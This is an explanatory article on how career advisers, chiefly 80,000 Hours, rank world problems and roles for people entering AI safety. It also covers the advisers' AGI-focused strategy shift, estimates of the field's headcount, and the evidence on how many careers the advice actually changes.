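# Career-advice problem rankings and where people entering AI safety go

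## Who gives career advice to people entering AI safety?

AI safety is the work of keeping advanced artificial intelligence from doing catastrophic harm. It includes technical research on how AI systems behave, as well as policy, security and running the organisations that employ the researchers. The field is young and has no standard degree or licence, so most entrants start elsewhere, such as in a computer science course, the civil service or a software firm. A handful of non-profits advise them, mostly for free. They publish articles on which world problems are worth devoting a career to, list vacancies and talk to people one to one. The best known is 80,000 Hours.

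### 80,000 Hours

Benjamin Todd and the philosopher William MacAskill founded 80,000 Hours in Oxford in 2011. The name is the length of a working life at 40 hours a week, 50 weeks a year, for 40 years. In *How we rank the world’s most pressing problems (and why)*, a chapter of the organisation's career guide, Todd traces the idea to data that the philosopher Toby Ord showed him on how much ill health different medical treatments remove per dollar. The best treatments removed about 60 times as much as the median one. The founders applied the same kind of comparison to careers. They began with global poverty, then turned to factory farming and later to threats to future generations. By 2016 they were writing that AI would probably be the most transformative technology of their lifetimes.

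80,000 Hours (2026) aims to help "talented people move into careers that tackle the world's most pressing problems". In practice, its strategy now centres on AI risks: systems that escape human control, small groups that use AI to seize power, and AI-assisted biological weapons. The staff announced this narrower focus in April 2025 in *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, roughly means a system that can do most economically valuable mental work. The staff say they would change course if AI no longer looked like the most pressing problem. That judgement rests on the scoring method behind their ranked list of problems.

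80,000 Hours had 50 staff by early 2026, according to its *Half-year update*. Twelve worked in career services and fifteen in operations, and most of the others made the podcast, videos and website. The organisation had received about £45 million in donations up to January 2026, according to *Our donors*, including more than £20 million from Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker funded mainly by Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. It has two legal entities, a non-profit company and a charity, which the Charity Commission's register entry *80,000 Hours Foundation* dates to March 2025. Staff told a reader that it has both because advising someone who is weighing a job at a for-profit firm falls outside what the regulator regards as clearly charitable. Several large employers of AI safety researchers are for-profit AI companies.

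Some of the services are the same for everyone. The website publishes problem profiles, articles that each argue for working on one world problem and explain how to enter the field. The podcast consists of long interviews, and the video team posts documentary-style films about advanced AI on a YouTube channel, AI in Context. The job board lists openings that staff have selected as valuable, and since late 2025 a user portal has added recommendations and a way to track applications. Each additional user of these services costs the organisation almost nothing. Its stated audience is English-speaking students and professionals aged about 18 to 45, as well as the chatbots that serve them, so some people will get the advice without visiting the site.

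Other services deal with one person at a time and are scarce. People apply for a call with an adviser, who compares options with them, introduces them to specialists and offers further support. Koehler (2026), who coordinated a hiring round at 80,000 Hours, reports that each adviser takes 10 to 12 calls a week, so the team has to choose whom it talks to. An AdvisorBot, still a test version at the end of 2025, helps people prepare for the call. Headhunting staff start from an employer's vacancy and look for candidates, partly in a database of people who have sent in their details. Roughly half the people eventually hired in these searches had never been in that database, according to an August hiring notice (80,000 Hours, 2026).

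### The other advisers

Probably Good is the nearest equivalent to 80,000 Hours, with a wider remit. It advises on many causes and on any career that is good for both the person and the world. In May 2026, a reader asked how it differed from 80,000 Hours and others, and Probably Good (2026) replied in *We grew ~10x last year* that it covered more causes, audiences and services. It had relaunched its job board in April 2026. Its growth followed a large grant from Coefficient Giving in late 2024, so the same funder supports both of the main general advisers.

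*AISafety.com* is a directory and gives no personal advice. Søren Elverlin funded it and built it with a group of volunteers as a "list-of-lists" of courses, communities, events, jobs and funders for newcomers. It is still running. Its home page, *Find your place in the AI safety ecosystem*, showed events for May 2026, and its weekly newsletter, *AI Safety Events & Training*, was active in June. According to the credits in its launch announcement, the site took its job listings from the 80,000 Hours board, so an entrant who checked both sites for vacancies would have seen the same selection on both.

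Animal Advocacy Careers gives career advice focused on animal welfare, which can also lead people who might have gone into AI safety to choose something else. It was hiring at the end of 2025, when its *Content Specialist* (2025) described its work as steering professionals towards roles that help animals, and it was advertising for another career adviser in July 2026. BlueDot Impact mainly teaches, running online courses on AI safety where many people first meet others who want the same jobs. Services such as High Impact Professionals and Consultants for Impact help people with ten or twenty years of work experience change direction without becoming students again. Several of these organisations share a discussion group, and in 2025 their staff met in London and drew up an overview of what each does best.

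### One entrant's route

Tomasz, an invented example, is 27 and prices policies for an insurance company in Leeds. He has a mathematics degree and a vague wish to do something about climate change. A film on YouTube leads him to the 80,000 Hours website, where he reads *How AI could create the world's biggest problems* (Qureshi, 2026). The article argues that AI risks come first and ends with links to the job board and the advising team. It is the first advice that could move him from climate change to AI, but 80,000 Hours knows least about him at this stage, and every reader gets the same argument.

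A newcomer to AI safety might sign up for a course. *The Effective Altruism Opportunities Board*, a public listing, included a typical one with a deadline in July 2026. It was a remote course on the core ideas of technical AI safety, held in discussion groups, and the listing gave testing one's fit as one of its purposes. A newcomer who picked a policy course that month instead would have met different people, read different material and probably applied for different jobs. The only advice newcomers get on this choice is the order in which the lists show the courses.

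Then he gets a call with an adviser, who is the first person in the process to ask what he is already good at. His answer could change his direction sharply. The career guide advises people with a developed skill to usually look for a way to apply it to a pressing problem, and gives the example of a great economist, who should not drop everything to become a biologist. For Tomasz, that may mean working on who should pay when AI systems cause damage, a subject close to insurance, and leaving the study of neural networks to others on his course. If he does not get a call, he has to work this out himself from general articles.

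Next he applies for fellowships, which are selective training programmes that last some weeks or months and lead into AI safety work. They usually come with a mentor, whose interests start to shape his. Finally he applies for jobs, many of which he finds on the same job board that the others on his course use. He has also entered his details in the 80,000 Hours user portal. 80,000 Hours shares these details with organisations that work on catastrophic AI risks when they are hiring, so an employer he has never heard of might write to him. This can lead him to jobs that the other applicants are not looking at.

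Neel Nanda was a mathematics undergraduate who expected to go into finance or take a master's degree. According to the career guide, 80,000 Hours introduced him to researchers and helped him find several internships. He now leads a team at Google DeepMind that studies how AI models work internally. He has said that the conversations made the path seem more concrete and realistic. However, 80,000 Hours chose this story to illustrate its own success, and Nanda had heard of technical AI safety before anyone advised him. It is unknown what he would have done without the advice.

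### How many people work in the field

Nobody keeps a register of AI safety workers, and published figures range from a few hundred to a few thousand, partly because the field has grown. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* puts the number of people working full time to reduce risks from advanced AI at a few dozen in 2017 and over a thousand by 2025. Hilton's *How many people are working (directly) on reducing existential risk from AI?* (2023) estimated 400 full-time equivalents (90% interval 200 to 1,000), about three quarters of them in technical research. Hilton thought about 800 more people worked in complementary roles, but was highly uncertain about that figure.

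The 2026 career guide says that about 1,000 people do research on alignment and control. Alignment means making AI systems act as their designers intend, and control means safeguards that hold even if alignment fails. The note for this figure leads to a single tally from September 2025, which counted about 600 technical and 500 non-technical staff. The non-technical staff work on policy, advocacy and similar matters, so a strict count of alignment and control researchers would be closer to 600.

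Most of the remaining disagreement comes from the tally's method. Its compiler listed every AI safety organisation he could find, visited their websites and estimated the staff of each. This misses university researchers who do relevant work under another name and, as one critic pointed out, many Chinese groups. The staff estimates can also be too low or too high. A member of the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley thought his centre had about 18 technical staff where the tally had 10, while someone at a Cambridge institute listed with 25 said perhaps a quarter of them worked on the risks in question. Qureshi thinks the total of 1,100 is too low because it leaves people out, and puts the number who focus on the most important AI risks at "a few thousand". That is probably nearer the truth for the whole field, but it has no list behind it, so outsiders can't check it.

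The career guide uses the figure of 10,000 in two ways. Todd guesses that under 10,000 researchers are building the most advanced AI. He also tells readers that by switching now they could be among the first 10,000 people to help reduce the risks, which implies that fewer than 10,000 people are already doing so, possibly far fewer.

In March 2026, a newspaper columnist outside this circle estimated that the people focused on safety at the AI companies might all fit on one transatlantic flight, which would make them a few hundred (Olson, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*). Her estimate leaves out universities, government institutes and charities, but it uses a wider definition of safety that includes present faults such as errors and damage to users' mental health. The 2025 tally counted only 85 technical safety staff at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind together,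 and much of the gap may come from differences in what each author counted as safety.

### What one more person adds

These numbers matter to an entrant because the case for joining rests partly on neglectedness, meaning how few people and how little money a problem already has for its size. For example, a small town might have a food bank and a night shelter, both run by volunteers, and the local newsletter might name the food bank as the place that most needs help.

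The first few volunteers at the food bank make a great difference, because without them the food stays in its boxes. The fifteenth is useful, but the fortieth mostly stands around. The marginal value of volunteering is what one more volunteer adds, given those already there. Economists call its decline as more people arrive diminishing returns. Herding happens when more people choose an option than it merits because they follow the same signal or each other. For example, everybody in town might read the same newsletter, or see their neighbours setting off, and keep going to the food bank long after the shelter has become the better choice. A crowd alone doesn't show herding, because the food bank may have useful work for forty people.

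Congestion occurs when more people want to help than there are places for them. If a food bank organiser can supervise twelve people in a shift and sixty turn up, each new arrival does little except lower the others' chances of getting a place, and the organiser spends the morning choosing among them instead of sorting food. Even as the queue grows, the food bank may still need help on weekdays or someone who can drive the van.

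In a note to the career guide, Todd compares AI risk with global health by assuming logarithmic returns, meaning that each doubling of resources adds the same amount of good. If *n* people working on a problem do *k* log *n* good in total, the next person adds about *k*/*n*. On this assumption, an entrant to a field of 600 adds five times as much good as the same entrant to a field of 3,000, and both are defensible sizes for AI safety today, depending on the definition. The formula is a simplification that leaves out supervision. Where mentors are scarce, the value of one more beginner could fall much faster than 1/*n*, while the value of one more mentor might hardly fall at all.

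The people who give the advice know about this problem. Todd writes that not everyone should work on the top-ranked issue, that an excellent opening on a lower-ranked problem beats a mediocre one on the first, and that people who spot the next neglected problem "ahead of the crowd" could do more good still. Yet most readers receive only the advice that is the same for everyone: one ranked list, one job board that other sites have copied, and the same few films and interviews. Calls, introductions and headhunting can send two similar people in different directions, but they are much scarcer. The question is whether advice shared by so many entrants spreads them across the places where each would add the most or concentrates them in the same few.

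## How are problems and roles ranked, and what does a high rank mean?

80,000 Hours publishes a problem ranking, a list of world problems ordered by how much good one more person could do by working on each, given the people and money already devoted to it. Nobody can measure this directly, so the staff split it into three quantities that are easier to estimate.

### The three factors

80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* defines all three. Scale is the good that people would do by solving the whole problem. Solvability is the share of the problem they would solve by doubling the resources that now go into it. Neglectedness depends on how small those resources are, because one more person is a larger percentage increase in a small field than in a big one. The definitions make more sense with the units written out:

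Good done per extra person = (good done ÷ % of problem solved) × (% of problem solved ÷ % increase in resources) × (% increase in resources ÷ extra person)

When the factors are multiplied, the percentage of the problem solved and the percentage increase in resources each appear once in a numerator and once in a denominator, so they cancel and leave good done per extra person. Looser definitions make it easy to count the same merit twice, for example by calling a problem both solvable and neglected because nobody has tried the obvious remedy.

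Suppose that eliminating illness A would add 10 million years of healthy life each year. A thousand people work on it, and doubling their number would eliminate a tenth of the illness. One more person raises the workforce by 0.1%, which eliminates about 0.01% of the illness and adds 1,000 healthy years a year. Illness B is ten times as large and just as solvable, but a million people already work on it, so one more person there adds only 10 healthy years a year.

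To make such calculations easier, the framework converts each factor into points. Two points represent a tenfold difference, so the scores can be added.

| | Illness A | Illness B |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy years gained each year if solved | 10 million (10 points) | 100 million (12 points) |
| Share solved by doubling the effort | 10% (6 points) | 10% (6 points) |
| People already working on it | 1,000 (6 points) | 1 million (0 points) |
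| Total | 22 points | 18 points |
| Gain from one more person | 1,000 years a year | 10 years a year |

The staff are reasonably confident in a gap of four points, a hundredfold difference. They treat a gap of three points or fewer as a close call, although three points is still about a thirtyfold difference. Their caution seems justified, since the article itself contains a scoring error. In one example, a problem with 1,000 workers and $10 billion a year scores 4 for neglectedness, but the table beside it gives $10 billion a year a 2.

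Two illnesses are easy to compare because both can be measured in years of healthy life. To compare an illness with the risk of human extinction, the staff need an exchange rate. Their table treats a 0.01% cut in extinction risk as equal to 10 million healthy years each year, or to an extra $1 trillion of annual world output. They call these trade-offs extremely uncertain, admit that they don't fully explain them, and add that the yardsticks don't reflect their latest thinking. Changing the rate by a factor of 100 would move every extinction risk by four points, the same gap that the staff treat as grounds for confidence.

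A problem's score also depends on how broadly people define it. Malaria scores better than global health as a whole because it is an especially promising part of it. Similarly, a promising branch of AI safety with five researchers could outscore AI safety as a whole.

### Why the size of a field matters so much

80,000 Hours can use neglectedness as a proxy for marginal value because it assumes logarithmic returns, meaning that each doubling of resources produces the same gain. If one problem receives $1 billion a year and another receives $10 billion, doubling the second's funding costs ten times as much. Both doublings solve the same share of their problem, so a dollar solves ten times as large a share of the first. 80,000 Hours' *How to choose which world problem to focus on* concludes that, all else equal, a problem that is ten times more neglected offers ten times the impact.

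The evidence that returns diminish is stronger than the evidence that they diminish logarithmically. The guide cites work by four economists who found that progress in crop yields, medicine and computer chips takes more and more research effort, but this pattern need not be logarithmic. Todd thinks a logarithm is the most plausible shape, though he says returns might fall somewhat faster or slower. He also expects increasing returns in some cases, such as inside an organisation or on an issue with fewer than 100 people working on it.

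The right way to count resources depends on the kind of problem. Malaria nets last about two years, so the relevant figure is recent spending. A vaccine needs inventing only once, so everything ever spent on the research counts. Some of AI safety is more like the vaccine, and there a count of this year's staff would miss past work that newcomers no longer need to do.

Neglectedness matters only where people take the easiest gains first, and this assumption fails for a problem with a fixed price. In early 2017, 80,000 Hours replaced its qualitative score for solvability with the percentage of a problem that doubling its resources would solve. A reader responded with the example of a drug that costs $1 billion to develop. If the project has $10 million, doubling its budget pays for another 1% of the drug. If it has $100 million, doubling pays for another 10%. Solvability is ten times higher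 in the second case and neglectedness ten times lower, so an extra dollar buys the same progress in both. A field can also be small for a good reason. For example, few researchers work on preventing ageing itself, partly because many scientists believe it is very hard.

### How AI reached the top of the list

In *A 15-year search for the world's most pressing problem*, Todd says the founders' route to AI began when they compared helping poor people at home with helping the poorest people abroad. The poorest people abroad are about 20 times poorer than the poor in rich countries, so he reckoned that money should do about 20 times as much good there. Choosing the best health programmes might add another factor of five, for a hundredfold difference in total.

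They kept looking for larger groups that received less help, and moved from farmed animals to future generations, who can't vote or buy anything. This led them to dangers that could end civilisation. They wrote about catastrophic pandemics in 2014 and ranked AI first in 2016, the year an artificial neural network mastered the board game Go much sooner than expected. Todd ranks climate change lower because he thinks it is very unlikely to end civilisation and because it is less neglected. He estimates worldwide climate finance at about $1.6 trillion a year, compared with probably less than $10 billion for preventing the worst pandemics.

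80,000 Hours first published the framework in April 2016. It reports that its scores made work on some problems look 10,000 times as effective as work on others, but that its staff did not believe the differences were that large. They argue that a very high score may reflect a mistake, and that work on an unfashionable problem can turn out useful in ways nobody foresaw. 80,000 Hours now makes the more modest claim that work on the most pressing problems can be 100 to 1,000 times more valuable, in expectation, than work on familiar causes such as education in rich countries.

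The early list scored each problem on all three factors, and the blog post *Best problems to work on?* plotted the scores in three dimensions. The staff later dropped them. The organisation's website director explained why in *Should 80,000 Hours be more transparent about how they rank*, a thread on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for a movement that looks for the ways to do the most good. She wrote that the rough calculations had not really been driving the staff's views and that the results looked more precise than they were, though the three factors still substantially shaped their thinking. The formula therefore explains what the staff are trying to estimate, but readers can't use it to reproduce the order.

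The largest recent revision came in June 2025, when 80,000 Hours' *Updates to our list of the world's most pressing problems* announced one continuous ranking in place of separate categories. 80,000 Hours also removed the "meta" problems, which were building the effective altruism movement, improving how institutions make decisions, and researching global priorities. The staff had never found a good way to rank these against the problems they were meant to help solve. They still value this work and moved it to their advice on roles. They also merged nuclear weapons into great power conflict and added a new problem near the top of the ranking, the use of AI to seize power.

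By June 2026 the site's menu listed the main problems in this order: AI systems that seek power, extreme concentration of power, engineered pandemics, great power conflict, factory farming, global health, and climate change. A second group of "emerging priorities" included the moral status of digital minds. At the time of the forum thread, climate change ranked fifth. Animal welfare and global health were outside the top group then, but now rank above climate change.

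### Who decides the order

The website director described the process in the same thread. She surveyed staff and outside advisers for their personal rankings, discussed them with colleagues, and then decided how to combine them, without a vote or formula. She acknowledged that her own views would probably have an outsized influence, although she put a lot of weight on other people's. She also started from the existing list and adjusted it, which gave an advantage to AI, the top-ranked problem since 2016.

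80,000 Hours does not publish these surveys. A reader noticed that the website named only six outside advisers, all closely connected to effective altruism and to longtermism, the view that helping future generations should be a key moral priority. The director replied that the staff also consulted many people it did not list. She wrote that finding credible specialists willing to give their time was harder than finding people who shared the staff's values.

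80,000 Hours says its current list draws on research and advice from two organisations, Coefficient Giving and Forethought. Coefficient Giving funds 80,000 Hours and devised the first version of the framework. Forethought is a research group in Oxford that MacAskill, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, set up to study how AI will affect society. The two organisations' advice may well be right, but their agreement with the ranking is weak evidence that the ranking is right, because all three organisations share people, money and assumptions.

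The staff say they are "pretty sure" that the exact order is wrong in at least some ways. They list the assumptions that affect it most: that AGI could arrive soon and transform the world, that catastrophic risks deserve special attention, that all future generations matter, and that people should accept a small chance of success if the payoff is large enough. A reader who rejects all four would give AI less prominence and rank factory farming and global health higher. One who also gives no moral weight to animals might put global health first. But someone who cares only about people alive today and expects AGI by 2030 could still plausibly put AI and biological risks at the top.

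One contributor to the forum thread suggested several rankings instead of one, each with its own measure. He guessed that farmed animals would come first for welfare over the next few decades, biological risks for global catastrophes over the same period, and AI for extinction this century. Separate rankings would have made the value judgements visible in the list itself, but the 2025 revision took the opposite approach.

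### How the staff rank roles

80,000 Hours also ranks roles. An archived copy of the site's menu from April 2024 lists technical research on AI safety first and AI governance, meaning work on policy and institutions, second. By September 2025 the two had swapped places in a list of eleven. 80,000 Hours described the order as a rough judgement of expected impact, holding fixed personal fit, which is how well a particular person would do in a role compared with others who could take it. According to the website director, the staff also moved a role down if most people could not follow it, which is why no guide recommends becoming president of the United States. A high rank therefore partly reflects how many readers could take the role.

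In 2026 the staff gave up most of the order. 80,000 Hours' *Top career paths* puts six roles first and labels each a "key bottleneck":

- AI safety fieldbuilding, which means getting more people to work on the problem
- grantmaking
- pandemic prevention and biosecurity
- US electoral politics
- scaling organisations
- technical governance, which brings technical expertise into policy

The others follow in mostly alphabetical order. Technical research, which was first in 2024, now comes after AI safety advocacy and before work related to China. But in June 2026 the site's menu still listed AI governance first and technical research second, so the role that entrants took to be ranked highest depended on which part of the site they used.

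"Key bottleneck" has no stated definition, but the guide to one of the six suggests what it means. According to 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety*, money for the field is growing fast but few people are available to decide how to spend it, so much of the new funding could take years to reach anyone. A bottleneck in this sense is a role in which a shortage of people holds up other people's work. The case for fieldbuilding is different. In 2025 the staff argued that persuading two people as talented as you to work on pressing problems does twice as much good as doing the work yourself. That is true only if both of them find something useful to do.

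Coefficient Giving has an interest here too, because grantmaking is its business. The grantmaking guide discloses that the organisation is the largest funder in AI safety and once employed the guide's author. As of June 2026, readers also had no dedicated guide to getting a role in two of the six bottlenecks, scaling organisations and technical governance.

Personal fit is supposed to adjust the ranking for each reader. In the problem framework it is worth up to four points, which can make a hundredfold difference between problems, because the best performers in a field often have 10 to 100 times the impact of the median performer. Suppose Tomasz, the insurance pricer from the previous section, gives himself two points for AI risk, where he would be a reasonable fit, and four for climate change, where he could become a leading expert on flood insurance. He should then choose climate change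 unless AI risk is more than ten times as pressing.

Tomasz can't complete this calculation, because the published list ranks the problems without showing how much more pressing one is than the next. The second problem could be half as pressing as the first, or a hundredth as pressing. The staff say that even the problems near the bottom are far more pressing than what most people work on, so the gaps within the list are probably smaller than the gap between the list and everything else. If so, fit should often decide between two listed problems. But Tomasz's scores are also guesses, and the staff warn that people underestimate how knowledgeable and passionate they can become about a new subject.

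### The 2025 turn to AGI

80,000 Hours had ranked AI first for nine years when it announced its narrower focus in April 2025, and the change was mainly in what staff would stop doing. They gave three main reasons: AGI could plausibly arrive within a decade, governments and companies had not yet settled the laws and norms that would govern it, and the organisation had too few writers and researchers to cover AI well alongside everything else. Until January 2026, the announcement referred to AGI by 2030. Staff now think AGI is more likely to arrive between 2030 and 2035 than before 2030, though they don't give either period more than a 50% chance.

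The effect varied between services. The advisers were already prioritising people interested in AI risk. The job board kept listing non-AI jobs but held them to a higher bar, since adding one takes little time away from finding AI jobs. Articles on different subjects compete for the same writers, so 80,000 Hours virtually stopped producing new ones unrelated to AGI. It still covered biosecurity risks that AI makes worse.

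Many of the objections on the forum were about newcomers. One commenter admired the new direction but wanted a separate organisation for it, with the old name kept for advice across many causes. She argued that a smaller group would find it very hard to rebuild thirteen years of reputation and search traffic, and that the world would still need experts on nuclear weapons and pandemics if AGI were five years away. In *The recent pivot by 80 000 hours to focus on AI*, a prospective student said the old list of problem profiles had led them to move from clinical medicine towards biosecurity. The student also complained that the organisation had given other advisers no warning, which left them no time to fill the gap. That is only one person's experience, and engineered pandemics are still near the top of the list. Somebody drawn to global health would now find older material and a much stronger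 push towards AI.

An 80,000 Hours staff member replied that they had considered a separate website, but that it would not have answered the main question of how to use their existing staff and audience. The existing site, he wrote, did not reflect how urgent they thought AI was. He conceded that a narrower focus might reach fewer of their traditional readers and could reduce their impact on AI. Another defender thought that the influential people in effective altruism had favoured AI for years, and that young people could judge the advice better now that the organisation said so openly.

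Others worried about credibility if AI progress levelled off. The staff accepted that their reputation might suffer, but said slower progress would probably be better for the world, and that they had to act on their best estimate while stating its uncertainty. This answer is reasonable for the organisation but offers less to someone who left another career because of a predicted date. The staff did also say they would warn readers that a plan built on fast progress is a bet.

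In the announcement, the staff gave no condition for going back to their earlier strategy. They set a fairly high threshold for changing course and said they planned to identify signs that they were wrong, but they named none. They moved their forecast from 2030 to the next decade without changing the strategy, which is consistent with their reasoning, since ten years is still a short time to prepare. But outsiders can't tell how far the forecast would have to move before the strategy changed.

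The shift also affected the ranking, because 80,000 Hours no longer actively investigates problems unrelated to advanced AI and says its views on them are unlikely to stay current. The AI entries reflect recent work, while the entries on factory farming and global health rest mostly on past research. Neglectedness can change quickly. If rich countries cut their aid budgets, for example, global health becomes more neglected and one more person working on it can do more good, but its place on the list might stay the same.

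### A rank is not a share

A problem's high rank is a claim about the value of one more person working on it, given how many already do. The staff hope that a majority of the people who use their advice will try to work on one of the problems on the main list, though not all on the first, and they say the list would have to be completely different if everybody followed it. They think it is safe to assume that most of the world will carry on as before. It is harder to say whether that assumption is also safe within a field as small as AI safety.

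The staff recommend that a group think in terms of a portfolio, meaning the ideal spread of people across problems and which problems are furthest below their ideal number. This can give a very different answer from the ranking. Suppose that returns are logarithmic, with 10 people working on a narrow problem, where *n* people do log *n* total good, and 100,000 on a broad one, where they do 1,000 log *n*. The next person adds about 1/10 on the narrow problem and 1/100 on the broad one, so the narrow problem ranks first by a factor of ten. Yet the best division of all 100,010 people would put only about 100 on the narrow problem, roughly 90 more than it has now.

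## How many people does the advice move?

Advice that is the same for everyone can crowd a field only if enough people act on it. Published figures measure four different things. Reach is the number of people who see the advice. Self-reported influence is what people say shaped their plans. A placement is a person who got a job or another opening through one of the services. A counterfactual placement is a hire or career change that would not have happened without the adviser. Only counterfactual placements count people whom the advice moved, and they are the hardest to establish. 80,000 Hours measures its reach in millions, while its best-supported counterfactual placements number a few dozen.

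### Reach

80,000 Hours published the figures below in a review of its work from 2023 to mid-2025. They cover every problem it advises on, so a reader interested only in climate change counts too.

| | 2020 | 2022 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Website visits | 3.5 million | 4.6 million | 6.6 million |
| Newsletter subscribers at year end | 179,000 | 279,000 | 563,000 |
| Clicks on job-board vacancies | 147,000 | 432,000 | 962,000 |
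| Applications for a call | 909 | 5,663 | 9,444 |
| Calls held | 284 | 1,423 | 1,317 |

One person can make many visits, and most visits are short. Readers spent 157,000 hours on the site in 2024, an average of less than a minute and a half per visit. The podcast audience spent about 375,000 hours.

The organisation also paid for much of its growth, so its subscriber count partly reflects advertising spending. It spent $4.8 million over two and a half years on social media adverts and on sponsoring YouTube creators, and its newsletter list more than tripled between the end of 2021 and the end of 2024. In the second quarter of 2025, staff concluded from the results that the adverts were not attracting promising users cheaply enough, and decided to cut marketing from about $3 million a year to about $1 million. Newsletter growth slowed and website visits fell in the second half of 2025, which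 80,000 Hours attributes mainly to the reduced marketing.

Advisers' time limits the number of calls, so calls did not grow with the audience. Applications rose by two thirds between 2022 and 2024 while the number of calls fell slightly, and by 2024 there was about one call for every seven applications.

People take about two years on average to go from hearing of 80,000 Hours to making an important career change, according to the staff member who ran its marketing in 2022, writing in the discussion under its *80,000 Hours two-year review* (2023). She added that people who arrive through marketing seem less inclined to use the advice. With a two-year average, many of the people who subscribed in 2024 would change careers in 2026, if at all.

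### What people say influenced them

80,000 Hours cites the 2024 EA Survey of people involved in effective altruism as evidence of its influence. In the survey, 59% of respondents said 80,000 Hours was important for getting involved in the movement, more than named any other factor. When asked what had most increased their ability to do good, 34% named 80,000 Hours, second only to personal contacts.

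These results describe people in effective altruism, a different group from people in AI safety. Nobody knows the true make-up of the movement, so Rethink Priorities, the research group that runs the survey, can't tell how representative its 2,078 respondents are. 80,000 Hours had also sent 18.5% of them to the survey. Without them, the 59% falls to 53%, and 80,000 Hours still comes first.

The wording of the questions is a bigger problem for inferring cause. Respondents could tick any number of factors as important for getting involved, and those who ticked at least one ticked 3.7 on average, so a person who credits 80,000 Hours usually credits a friend, a book or a local group as well. The 34% covers only the previous twelve months and combines the website, the podcast, the job board and the calls. Neither question was about what respondents would have done without 80,000 Hours.

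In *EA Survey 2022*, 58% of respondents named 80,000 Hours as important for getting involved. The share was almost the same two years later, although the newsletter list had doubled in that time. That fits the staff's finding that adverts brought in less interested readers. It could also mean that every route into the movement changed at a similar pace, leaving the shares unchanged.

In the same survey, about 1,850 people rated how much of the movement's resources each problem should get. *EA Survey 2024 Cause Prioritization*, by Pedersen and Moss, reports that 35% made AI risks the top priority and about 70% put them at or near the top. Pedersen and Moss compared these ratings with age, gender, student status and involvement in the movement, and found that the most involved people rated AI higher. They did not compare the ratings with use of 80,000 Hours, so it is unknown whether people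 who credit 80,000 Hours are more likely than other respondents to favour AI. If they are, the advice may have changed their views, or they may have sought out 80,000 Hours because they were already worried about AI and it ranks AI first.

### Placements

80,000 Hours knew of 142 people who got an opening in 2024, including volunteer projects and grants as well as jobs, that they had found on its job board. Staff think the true figure could be up to three times as high, or 426, because hires take time to come to light and many people never report them. The board received nearly 6,800 clicks for every known placement, or about 2,300 per placement if the true figure is 426.

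80,000 Hours staff later asked employers directly and learned from 91 organisations of about 181 more placements through the board. 80,000 Hours did not say in which years these people were hired, so the 181 can't be added to the 142 or treated as the figure for 2025. Among the 45 organisations that gave usable answers, about 21% of the top candidates had applied through the board. Employers' median satisfaction with the board was 8 out of 10, the same as in 2024, though it was sending them more weak applicants than before.

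The 21% is the best evidence that the board matters to employers, because it comes from the people doing the hiring rather than from grateful users. But it is a share of candidates, not hires, and it does not show what would have happened without the board. Suppose Tomasz, the insurance pricer, finds a job on AI liability there, applies and gets it. 80,000 Hours can fairly count that as a placement, but if a friend from his course would have sent him the same advert the next day, the board made no difference. Even if he would never have seen the advert elsewhere, the field gained little if the runner-up would have done the job almost as well. Economists call it displacement when one person gets a post that another would otherwise have had, so total employment doesn't rise.

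80,000 Hours applies a stricter test to its headhunting. Between 2023 and mid-2025, its staff ran 491 searches and learned of 24 placements in which the search had made some difference, about one for every 20 searches. Some of the later searches had probably not yet led to a hire. In 15 cases in 2025, the employer hired someone who had not applied by another route and whom it was not already considering. This supports the claim that the employer would not otherwise have hired that person. 80,000 Hours says these roles probably would have stayed unfilled, but the employer might have hired someone else a month later. Some of the people hired may also have left another AI safety organisation, which would then have lost a member of staff.

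The service has expanded since then. De Santis reports in *80,000 Hours is hiring for 6 roles* that by August 2026 it had helped place more than 40 people since the start of 2025, and had run 187 searches for 79 organisations in the latest quarter. "Helped place" is a looser description than the one used for the 15 cases, so the two counts may not measure the same thing.

### Turning career changes into one number

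A list of placements gives a volunteer project the same weight as leading a research team, and it leaves out everyone who changed career without using the job board. For some years, 80,000 Hours tried to solve both problems with a points system called impact-adjusted significant plan changes, which it explained in notes to its 2018 annual review.

80,000 Hours counted people who told staff that it had caused them to shift their career plans and that they expected to do more good as a result. Staff then scored each change at 1, 10, 100 or 1,000 points, based on how likely it was to have happened anyway and how much good it added. Harmful changes could score negative points. A typical 100-point change was a move into a promising post on a top-ranked path, such as AI strategy research at OpenAI, in significant part because of 80,000 Hours. A 10-point change often meant that a person had about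 a one in ten chance of reaching such a post. Becoming a typical signatory of a pledge to give to charity scored 1. The total was the sum of these points.

When staff designed the system, they meant 100 points to stand for roughly $1 million to $10 million of value, a tenfold range as wide as the gap between two buckets. The total also depended heavily on a few judgements. By the end of 2018 staff had recorded a single 1,000-point change, which counted as much as a thousand people signing the pledge. For the most valuable changes, they interviewed the person and often asked specialists in the field to guess how good that person would become. They lowered the score if the person did not follow through.

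The scoring had a deeper problem with how to share credit. Suppose a career change is worth 50 points, and a university group spends 49 hours on it while 80,000 Hours spends one. If the change needed both of them, each is responsible for all 50 points, and together they can claim 100. If either alone would have been enough, neither is responsible for any points, even though the change happened. 80,000 Hours acknowledged this flaw and said it had found no better system.

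In 2019 staff replaced the points with two measures. The first, the discounted impact-adjusted peak year, counts years of work at the height of a career, weights them by how much good the work does, and gives less weight to years further in the future. A person who stays in a field for twenty years therefore counts for more than one who leaves after two. But someone must judge how much good the work does, which depends on how pressing the problem is, so the estimate of how much good the ranking does depends partly on the ranking itself. A reader who thinks work on AI risk achieves little would put the total close to zero.

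Brenton Mayer, who was responsible for impact evaluation at the organisation until late 2022, called this measure the closest he had come to a single number, then listed its faults in the discussion under the two-year review. It lags by years and takes hundreds of hours to produce. Two staff members often score the same case differently, and the same person often gives it a different score on a second occasion. Most of the cases come from interviews in which 80,000 Hours' own staff ask people what the organisation did for them, which encourages polite answers. Outsiders can't check the cases because they are private. The measure also misses most of the organisation's impact and its side effects on other people, which would include displacement. Mayer preferred weighing several sources, including user surveys and usage data, to trusting one total, which seems right given those faults.

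The second, simpler measure counts "criteria-based plan changes", meaning people who took a different job or graduate course and think there is at least a 30% chance that they would not have done so without 80,000 Hours. In the 2022 user survey, 1,021 people, about half of those who answered, said 80,000 Hours had increased their impact, and 266 of them met the criteria. 80,000 Hours rated 19 of the 266 as most impressive and 69 more as moderately impressive.

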